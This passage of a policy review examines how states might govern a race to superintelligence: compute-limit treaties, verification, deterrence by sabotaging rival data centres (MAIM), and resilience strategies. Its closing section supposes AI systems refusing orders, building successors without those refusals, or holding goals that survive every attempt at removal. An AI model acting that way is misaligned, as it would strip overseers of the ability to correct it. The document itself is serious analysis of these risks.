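A lower ceiling of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models. These limits were strict even in 2025, when DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, had already used about three times the permitted maximum. Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities, and monitors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

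The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, which may be its most contentious part. Scher and colleagues defend the ban by estimating that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could secretly train it in a week. Work on specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, could continue.

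Research is harder to police than chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make monitoring them plausible, though they admit that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape notice. Credible information about a suspicious site could trigger a challenge inspection, with access required within 24 hours.

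A serious flaw in the draft treaty is that either the United States or China could veto a challenge inspection of its own territory. An Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first those two states are its only members. Each would still have its spies and satellites, but the treaty's strongest tool for resolving suspicion would fail in the most important case, when one of them suspects the other.

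Advances in AI have also made the draft less adequate. Its controls apply mainly to training, and Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to come before AI could automate AI research, because a system that can do so is dangerous to run as well as to train. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision. Negotiators who started now might also have to restrict the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

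They acknowledge that under such an agreement the United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose some benefits of better AI, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the monitoring powers. They also say that the political will does not yet exist, so they sketch a gradual route. It begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and reaches binding limits only later.

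### When the treaty permits force

Article XII, "Protective Actions", allows a member to use force on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to try. The target can be a state that never joined. Permitted measures include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. A country can leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it must give up or disable its large clusters, and members can still use force against it afterwards.

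Much of this resembles the preventive attack that the treaty is supposed to make unnecessary. Brundage sees a "critical distinction" between the two. A coalition enforcing a standard acts because a state has broken a well-defined rule, whereas a state that strikes alone does so partly because no such rule exists. With a clear redline, governments know how to avoid an attack or end one, and rivals no longer have to guess what each will tolerate. The treaty also eases Fearon's commitment problem by opening data centres to inspectors.

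The draft preserves only part of this distinction. Each member decides for itself whether the evidence justifies an attack, and the Council reviews the decision afterwards. Since the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, even in a state outside the treaty that never accepted the rule. A country that trained a large model for ordinary commercial use could therefore have its data centre targeted.

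Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is another reason for some doubt. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors had reported no violation, but Israel did not trust the inspections. A known standard prevents war only if the potential attacker accepts the inspectors' findings. The promise not to retaliate is weaker still, because a nuclear power would have to keep it after its data centre had been bombed, while denying that it had broken the treaty. Article XII might make force against a small state more predictable and limited, but it would add little to the restraint that the United States and China already feel from fear of each other's weapons.

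### The trouble with inspecting AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, doubt that states could verify limits on AI. Their chapter of the same collection places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, for two reasons that reinforce each other. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so inspectors have to examine the software closely to tell them apart. And AI is used so widely across the economy and the military that a close examination reveals other secrets. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host's tanks and aircraft, but one who can read a general-purpose model's code and training data might learn how the host plans to fight and what its companies know. States may therefore prefer to continue an arms race rather than accept the inspections needed to end it.

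Katzke and Futerman agree that controls on AI in general would fail, but they use an earlier paper by the same two scholars to argue that controls on superintelligence could work. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that stand out from ordinary ones, and no army or economy can depend on a system that does not yet exist. States could protect other secrets by keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI.

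The draft treaty avoids part of the problem in a similar way, because its ban on training runs above the limit covers both civilian and military runs, so inspectors usually need not tell them apart. But the treaty's technical body may allow larger runs for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and someone would have to check that those runs served the stated uses. The problem also returns below the limit, because inspectors must see all the code and data for a medium-sized run before they approve it. The claim that superintelligence would stand apart from the rest of the economy also fits a secret government project better than the present industry, in which the companies nearest to superintelligence sell their best models to the public and use them for their own research. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that inspectors could find the largest clusters, but the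 objection is strongest on the harder task of learning what those clusters are being used for.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, instead of limiting AI itself. Leading states and companies would form a cartel whose members built the two differently, for example with digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. Members would share advanced military AI only with countries that did the same, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. Companies might join to avoid losing business. The American chemical industry backed the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

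The cartel is easier to imagine than a worldwide halt, but it solves a different problem. Vaynman and Volpe say it can work only if the first state to reach AGI does not gain an advantage massive enough to eliminate its adversaries, and if no member can keep a secret lead for long. Katzke and Futerman begin by assuming that such an advantage exists. If it does, a government has too much to gain by cheating, and the cartel collapses. A rival also can't learn from a watermark on a drone's software whether a civilian laboratory has automated its research, since that work involves no weapon.

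## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction)

Unlike a treaty, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not depend on rivals reaching an agreement. It relies on the ability to disrupt a rival's AI project, which each great power arguably already has. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Their strategy also includes efforts to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading and to keep up in the competition, but the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), calls MAIM the linchpin of their approach.

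The idea of threatening data centres predates MAIM. In a 2023 op-ed quoted in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He wanted force to uphold an agreement, whereas under MAIM states would make the threat first, in the hope that agreement will follow.

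### From a rival's project to a threat

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a rival's superintelligence project is dangerous whether or not the rival keeps control of it. If the rival keeps control, it gains scientists and engineers better than any human ones. It could then develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including weapons that defeat a nuclear deterrent. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including the rival's own allies. A government can therefore feel threatened without first settling the debate about alignment. Promises would not help much either. Hendrycks and Khoja say that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, which is another case of Fearon's commitment problem.

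A third possibility is that the rival keeps control but gains only a modest lead. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy raised it in April 2025 in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They noted that China was only about six months behind, could probably steal American models, and could protect its nuclear forces. A defender of MAIM who commented on their article agreed that the gap between rivals is the deciding factor. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason for sabotage. But the defender worried that fully autonomous research, or recursion, could turn a short lead in time into a huge lead in ability.

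The next step in the argument is that other states can do something about it. Their options range from covert interference with training, through open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres. "Sabotage" here covers all of these, even the open attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja think the leading projects are badly exposed. The hardware costs billions of dollars and fills buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A laboratory that tried to protect itself against all this would fall behind its competitors.

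If both steps hold, a bid for AI dominance invites disruption, and a government that expects disruption has less reason to make the bid. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats an attempted recursion as the clearest example of such a bid. It does not oppose AI development in general, and this affects whether the threat could work.

### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* both predicts how states will behave and recommends how they should. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney conceded that the paper could have separated its predictions from its recommendations more clearly.

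Delaney reads the paper as saying that MAIM is already the default. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay by the same three authors, says only that they expect it to become the default as nations recognize the possibility. This weaker claim is easier to defend, since Mazarr saw no sign in 2026 that Washington or Beijing was thinking in these terms yet.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a rough probability. For simplicity, it assumes that the United States is ahead and China makes the threats.

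| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. Strictly, this excludes MAIM's best case, in which the threat works so well that China never has to attack, because the second claim requires attacks that cause a delay. The figures are also one analyst's judgement. Even so, a probability near one in four is far too low to call this outcome the default, but high enough that a defence ministry should plan for it.

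The recommendations are meant to make the danger more predictable. States would build an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses, so that the first response to an alarming project is mild and leaves time to negotiate. They would link disruption to specific security interests and keep discussing redlines with each other. They would put large data centres far from cities and military sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a general war. They would avoid fortifying their projects in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation, and would accept checks such as verifying where chips are and letting AI-assisted inspectors into data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest versions of MAIM need no new treaty, but that the more stable ones include verification and enforcement.

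MAIM makes the unusual demand that states leave their most valuable laboratories open to attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a regime needs security strong enough to keep models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage one another. AI could make that balance impossible, since better tools for criminals would raise the security a laboratory needs, and better tools for defenders might shut out even a well-equipped state. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM would not want laboratories to reach the highest standard of cybersecurity. Aschenbrenner and Parrack, by contrast, favor tight security because they see little value in an American lead that China can steal.

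The defender of MAIM even counts stealing a rival's model as disruption, because theft narrows the gap between the two states. Theft reduces the risk that one state will dominate the other, but not the risk of losing control of AI, because it leaves two states close to superintelligence instead of one.

Even if MAIM would work, people could disagree about whether it is desirable. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a long joint slowdown, and an American victory with no Chinese interference. People who think alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while those who expect alignment to go well and strongly prefer an American-led future will probably want the laboratories fortified against sabotage.

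### Would the threat deter anyone?

Three RAND analysts raised a basic objection within about a week of the paper's publication. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argued that a state told to halt its programme or lose it to sabotage would be about as badly off either way, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. David Abecassis of MIRI similarly doubted that an attack would harm a determined state enough to deter it.

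The difficulty comes from how the threat works. A threat of punishment makes an attempt costly, as nuclear retaliation would. A threat of denial only makes success unlikely, and MAIM is mostly of this kind. Let W be the value of winning the race, H the value of holding back, and S what a state has left after successful sabotage. Holding back is the better choice only if the chance that sabotage works is greater than

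(W − H) / (W − S)

In its simplest form, the RAND objection is that the threat of sabotage fails to deter a state if holding back is worth no more to it than being sabotaged. The probability of successful sabotage needed to deter that state is then 1, so even sabotage that works 99 times in 100 is not enough.

The best reply Hendrycks and Khoja can make is that MAIM ties the threat of sabotage to especially risky paths, above all recursion, so a state that complies keeps its AI industry and its human-led research. In the invented figures below, complying is worth 10 to the state. Sabotage leaves the state with 9 if it spoils only the forbidden project, or −50 if it cripples the whole industry.

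| Value of winning | Left after sabotage | Chance of success that sabotage needs in order to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 98.9% |
| 100 | −50 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | −50 | 94.3% |

So the reply answers the objection as Rehman and colleagues stated it, but it creates a new problem. A cautious government would be willing to carry out narrow, covert sabotage, but that hardly deters at all. Sabotage severe enough to deter would do lasting damage to another great power's economy, and that power might well treat it as war. The escalation ladder is supposed to solve this by letting mild early steps carry the threat of severe later ones, which works only if the rival believes the severe steps would follow.

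Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to be deterred, because such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would have less left for research. This is a fair point, since any delay gives others time. Their further claim, that fortifying a project despite warnings would confirm the state's belligerent intentions, is much less convincing. A government might protect its data centres because it feared thieves or terrorists, or because a rival had announced a policy of attacking them. Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening data centres for the sake of stability. If one state followed his advice, a rival that followed MAIM would mistake those precautions for preparations to dominate it.

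### Self-defence or coercion

Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance of power. Both descriptions can be true, because a state that threatens a rival to defend itself is still coercing that rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends more on their further claim that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. Precedent is against this claim. Israel called its attack on Osirak self-defence, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but a state that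 strikes before they do will look like an aggressor to its victim, whatever it intended.

It is also hard to tell who is bidding for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. Executives may see this as ordinary competition for customers, and their government may have no plan to dominate anyone. A rival government could still see the first attempt at a recursion as the act it should stop under MAIM.

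### What carries over from nuclear deterrence

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic of MAD in a formula for how much victory must be worth before a first strike makes sense:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

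Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I is the fixed loss from attempting it. With I at 1 and D at 100, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed makes sense if the prize is worth at least about 12. If the chance of success is 10%, the prize has to be worth at least 910. Missile submarines keep π close to zero, so in practice no prize is large enough.

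The same paper argues that waiting is not safe in an AGI race in the way it was during the Cold War. A state that reaches AGI and controls it will dominate the loser in every domain, so the loser cannot retaliate. If the winner loses control, the loser is ruined too. This counts against the analogy with MAD but supports MAIM, because if nobody can retaliate after a rival succeeds, deterrence has to work before then.

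Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD because it rests on preemption, in the loose sense that includes prevention, rather than retaliation. States would disrupt a project because it threatened them, whether or not anyone had attacked them first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage.

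This answers some of Wildeford and Delaney's criticism, but far from all of it. They list seven features that make MAD work and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack them. The last column of the table covers whether each objection still applies to a system based on prevention.

| Feature of MAD | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about MAIM | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear redline | Progress comes in small steps | Yes. A state has to know when to act |
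| States can see an attack coming | A state may hide its project, and outsiders may misjudge its power | Yes |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help attackers disguise themselves | Only in part |
| The victim can still retaliate | Nobody knows what would survive an AI attack | Mostly no. MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AI |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and a state can rebuild | Yes. Denial needs reliable sabotage |
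| Weapons don't launch themselves | AI may escape control | No. This is a reason to stop a project |
| Both sides understand the system | Few governments think in these terms | Yes, though this could change |

Two of the surviving objections, about redlines and monitoring rivals, are serious enough to need separate treatment. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that poor monitoring could lead a state to miss a breakthrough or sabotage harmless work. The defender of MAIM accepted that limited visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would succeed make MAIM less stable than MAD.

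Both sides oversimplify the question of attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that denial doesn't require attribution, because anonymous sabotage can ruin a project as thoroughly as open sabotage. But they also want early, mild attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. Such a warning is of little use if the rival mistakes it for a software fault, or doesn't know who sent it and so can't tell whose demands it would have to meet to prevent the next attack. An attacker that wants to be understood has to give up some of its deniability, and with it some of its protection from reprisals.

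The risk of those reprisals is Wildeford and Delaney's strongest objection to MAIM. MAIM may not need retaliation, but a sabotaged state can still retaliate. Unlike Iran, which could not answer an American attack with nuclear weapons, China and the United States can each use them against the other, which brings D back into the calculation on the side of the racing state. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

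Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals as proof that a vague threat can deter, since no rival seems to want to find out how severe a cyberattack on critical infrastructure would have to be to provoke retaliation. But if data centres count as critical infrastructure, the same threat applies to anyone who tries to carry out MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could go further by committing to massive retaliation, fortifying its laboratories and concealing their progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on redlines. The defender of MAIM thought such a policy plausible but destabilising. The analogy with MAD can't settle whether either government would follow through, because that depends on its leaders.

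Mazarr objects to the analogy more broadly. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes the first strike official policy. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the strike targets computers rather than an arsenal or a population. That difference matters if the strike remains a cyberattack, but it matters less for a missile strike, because the victim would have to guess how far the attack would go.

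### Is there a stable equilibrium?

A more sweeping objection is that threats of sabotage can never produce a stable equilibrium, in which no state gains by changing its behaviour on its own. Nobody wins a nuclear war, but the first state to build superintelligence might gain almost unlimited wealth and power. If the prize is infinite, any chance of escaping sabotage makes the attempt worthwhile. The rival knows this, so attacking serves it better than holding back.

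The figures above partly support this. Severe sabotage needs to be 60% reliable when winning is worth 100 and about 94% reliable when it is worth 1,000, and the requirement approaches 100% as the prize grows without limit. But no government acts as though a prize were infinite, and this one comes with a risk of catastrophe. If leaders think success has an even chance of ending in loss of control, and count that as a loss of 100, a prize of 100 is worth zero on average. They would do better to hold back and keep their 10, even without a threat of sabotage. An equilibrium can therefore exist, but it depends on what leaders believe about the prize and its risks.

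Hendrycks and Khoja write that if states are rational and take no cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable". This is a good reply to critics who blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, since poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. But Hendrycks and Khoja also concede, seemingly without meaning to, that threats alone will not keep the peace. The simplest version of MAIM, which relies on espionage and sabotage without any agreement, therefore describes the danger but does not provide stability, which has to come from added transparency and verification.

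"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that deterrence would lead states towards verification measures such as inspections. A wary government would be unlikely to accept a halt unless it could detect and stop cheating, and the ability to disrupt a rival's project gives it some of that assurance. The rival might open a data centre to inspectors to avoid an attack. This is a plausible way for states that don't trust each other to begin bargaining towards an agreement. Critics at RAND described a different path, in which each side watches the other's laboratories "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and the result is a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Inspectors in the data centres would make that less likely, but misreadings are most likely before they arrive, and nothing in MAIM ensures that this period will be short.

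Deterrence also weakens over time in other ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that as training needs less compute, a state might eventually not need the huge data centres that make its project easy to disrupt. The same concern led Scher and colleagues to propose a ban on research into better algorithms. If AI also helped laboratories to repair their software and catch intruders, the milder forms of sabotage would stop working first, and a rival determined to stop a project would be left with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja need MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify. That aim is modest enough to survive the objection, provided that states use those years to build verification.

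Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that deterrence would clearly reduce the danger of misalignment. It might buy time for safety research, but it might also encourage states to build AI systems for use against their rivals, and such systems would have more reason to seek power. They cannot say which effect would be larger, or whether MAIM would bring more risk of nuclear escalation than a race would. This doubt is significant because stability is the proposal's main attraction. They still think deterrence deserves further study, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed close.

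### MAIM in 2026

No revised version of MAIM has replaced the original proposal, and the September 2025 reply remains its fullest defence. Khoja thought the reply perhaps made the case for AI deterrence better than the original paper had. When Rendall and colleagues discussed the idea in October 2026, they still cited the original paper and its critics from 2025. The newer proposals have come from RAND. Mazarr suggests mutual pledges not to attack AI projects, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient. Both proposals aim to create stability by making an attack less useful, whereas MAIM relies on attacks remaining possible.

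The activity that MAIM is supposed to deter has come closer. The 2025 reply distinguishes a recursion from "current AI-assisted AI R&D", which was easy to do when people still did most of the work. The distinction became harder to draw during 2026, as Claude took the lead in more of Anthropic's research. A company that continued this way could reach full autonomy without taking any step that looked like a bid for dominance.

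## The case that war is unlikely and can be made less likely without threats

MAIM assumes that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival pull far ahead. Several analysts, most of them at the RAND Corporation, think governments would usually hold back, and that policy could give them more reason to. Their case starts with a 2025 study by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

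### When a preventive attack makes sense

Burdette and Demelash asked how continued rapid progress toward AGI would affect stability between states. They identified four variables that raise or lower the pressure to attack, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025). Each variable has a counterpart in the worked example above.

| Variable | Pressure rises when leaders expect | In the worked example |
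|---|---|---|
| The shift in power | A large, fast and lasting change | The fall from 0.5 to 0.1 |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Force to stop the decline | Victory settles everything |
| Cost of an attack | Little retaliation | The cost of 0.1 to 3 |
| Inevitability of conflict | The rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | The rival takes all it can |

The worked example sets the second and fourth variables at their most dangerous values. Suppose instead that the declining state thinks its rival might honour an even split of the later stake. If the loss from war is 0.1, the declining state should wait as long as it puts the chance of its rival honouring the split above about 71%. If the loss is 1, a 40% chance is enough.

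A leader who attacks has to hold several beliefs at once. According to Burdette and Demelash, the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Leaders must also believe that an attack would work without starting a general war, which could ruin them as surely as the rival's AGI. Each belief is open to doubt. Clark notes, for example, that a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the army.

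Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Nobody has built AGI, so there are no past cases to count, and their conclusion is a structured judgement that draws on scholarship about nuclear proliferation and earlier shifts in power. Other analysts weigh the same considerations very differently. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme of opinion on preventive conflict, and an article that Burdette wrote with three colleagues at the low extreme. Even a low probability of war between nuclear powers would justify a good deal of effort to lower it further.

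### Why the leader might be the one to attack

MAIM mainly concerns attacks by states that are falling behind. Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios for preventive military action and judged that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Their working paper made this comparison for preventive wars, while the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes it for preventive attacks, a broader category because a single strike need not lead to a war.

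Judging by the four variables, a state that alone has AGI might be a greater danger than a state that lags behind. Before anyone has AGI, a state would have to go to war over a forecast. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and so what it would lose by sharing it. It could use AGI to plan the attack and to defend itself against reprisals, so it would expect fewer losses and a better chance of success. It would also face a weaker target than a laggard would.

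The worked example supports the same conclusion. Suppose the monopolist would win a war today with probability 0.9, but only with probability 0.5 once its rival catches up. Its chance of winning falls by 0.4, just as the declining state's did before, and the stakes are unchanged.

| | State trying to prevent a monopoly | State trying to preserve its monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war now | 0.5 | 0.9 |
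| Chance once the rival succeeds | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| War pays if the rival's chance of success is above (war costs 0.1) | 25% | 5% |
| Peace pays if the cost of war is above (rival certain to succeed) | 2 | 4.4 |

The monopolist is more willing to fight because it would almost certainly win. But the 0.9 figure depends on AGI being able to overcome a nuclear deterrent, which Fearon doubts. A monopolist also has milder ways to stay ahead, such as export controls, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. A laggard with no hope of catching up may be more desperate. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

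The finding is plausible, but it depends heavily on how much military power AGI confers. If it is right, preventing war would require keeping lagging states from attacking and also getting the first state to reach AGI to leave its rivals' projects alone.

### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND sorts the ways to avert attacks on AGI projects into three groups. A state can protect its project by hardening, concealing or duplicating what an attacker would need to hit. It can also threaten to retaliate, or it can reassure its rival and reward it for keeping the peace, for example through transparency or agreements to share technology.

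Protection makes an attack less effective, retaliation makes it more harmful to the attacker, and reassurance makes conflict seem less inevitable. Sharing technology could also reduce the shift in power, which better protection or stronger threats cannot do.

Mueller's second approach, retaliation, still relies on a threat, but a state risks punishment only if it attacks another state's project, whereas under MAIM it risks sabotage by continuing its own. The threat of retaliation works best against missile strikes. A state has to rely more on protection against attacks that are hard to attribute, such as cyber sabotage or the assassination of researchers.

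Mueller also warns that stability depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. A government might attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Clark sees a dilemma here for anyone who advises governments, because learning how powerful AI could become helps officials prepare for it but also gives them the beliefs that make a preventive attack tempting.

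### AGI Rideout

In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller proposed AGI Rideout, a strategy that relies mainly on protection. They think an all-out race is itself a serious risk to the United States when each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. It would aim to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many choices open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

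If AGI depends on ever larger concentrations of computing power, Burdette and Demelash recommend building resilience through "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that no small group of sites becomes indispensable. Clark would also protect power plants and supply chains.

Under this strategy, resilient data centres give China less reason to attack the United States, and countermeasures against Chinese weapons give the United States less reason to attack China. In the worked example, the declining state had no reason to fight as long as its chance of winning a later war stayed above 0.4. A country that trusted its defences to keep its chance above that level could accept coming second in the race.

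This makes Rideout one of the more practical proposals in the debate, because a government can begin before any breakthrough and without trusting anyone. Brian Jackson, also at RAND, gives governments another reason to begin. His *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI. The countermeasures are the difficult part, because engineers would have to prepare for weapons that do not exist yet, and a rival that had automated its research might invent new ones faster than they could respond. Rideout is therefore most convincing if AI progress leaves the defender time to adapt.

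### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through many small steps, with larger gains in some fields than in others. He also thinks many of its discoveries will take years to bring a practical advantage. On this view, no state will suddenly be able to dominate another, so there is no obvious moment to attack. Mazarr worries more about a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, or a model causing harm on its own.

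He calls his alternative to MAIM Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would work together on dangers both fear, such as AI-designed biological weapons. Each would also watch the other's AI programmes closely, which takes technical skill as well as spies. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, for example, participants had to judge the technical claims implied by the timelines of a fictional Chinese crash programme. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would protect its AI industry and prepare the wider society for disruption, with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at running essential services when systems fail.

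Mazarr accepts that states trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. The declining state also has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself not to attack once its decline becomes frightening. Its promise not to attack becomes believable mainly when an attack would fail anyway, so resilience matters more to his plan than the pledge. Still, the pledge would give diplomats a starting point. According to CNAS, American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

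His forecast of gradual progress, published in February 2026, looks less secure since METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. The finding does not refute his argument, which rests largely on the slow step from a better model to usable power. But faster progress would leave governments less time to build the resilience he recommends. He also concedes that leaders who believe in a sudden shift might act on that belief even if they are wrong.

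### How a leading state could show restraint

States may also fear what a rival would do after winning the race, and a promise not to bomb data centres does not address that fear. Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could show that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They are not certain that such an advantage is possible, but a rival might attack merely because it believed that it was.

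Patell and Guest divide the commitment problem into two parts. The power shift problem is that incentives that restrain the United States today might not do so later. A penalty that looks enormous now could be trivial once AI has multiplied the country's economy. The type shift problem is that intentions change. Voters may replace a peaceful government with an aggressive one, or the same officials may become more ambitious once they are able to dominate.

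A government can try to prove its good intentions by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest model four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Could it reassure a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands, such as a public pledge | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
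| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the gain from trampling |

Sunk and instalment costs do not show that a state is peaceful, because an aggressive state would accept them too. It has even more reason than a peaceful state to avoid a preventive war, since it expects to dominate afterwards. A state that breaks a public pledge at least risks its reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments might have no means of punishing a country so much stronger than they are.

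A deposit looks more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. This would make attacking unprofitable for American leaders whether or not they were peaceful, so the deposit would not have to reveal which they were.

In the worked example, the declining state prefers peace only if it can count on 1.9 of the later stake, but after the breakthrough the rising state has reason to leave it just 0.4. The deposit must therefore be large enough that the rising state would lose at least 1.5 by breaking its word, which is more than today's entire stake. Chips might be a better deposit than money because they could become more valuable as AI improves. A superintelligent military might take them back, but it would have to do so before the host noticed the attack and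 destroyed them.

### Making domination impossible

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would remove the option of trampling. American AI systems might lack the abilities that trampling requires, or refuse to use them whoever gave the order. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need to confirm that known systems complied and that no secret systems existed. Ordinary research could also weaken such a guarantee, because a discovery made for medicine or industry might lead to a weapon.

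Automated AI research makes this harder still. A model that refused to help dominate another country might agree to build a successor that did not refuse. Each generation would have to pass the guarantee on to the next, and nobody knows how to ensure that. If engineers did learn how, a goal that survived every attempt to remove it could be the most convincing reassurance for China. But it would also prevent people from changing an AI system's goals when they find a mistake, which could make loss of control more likely.

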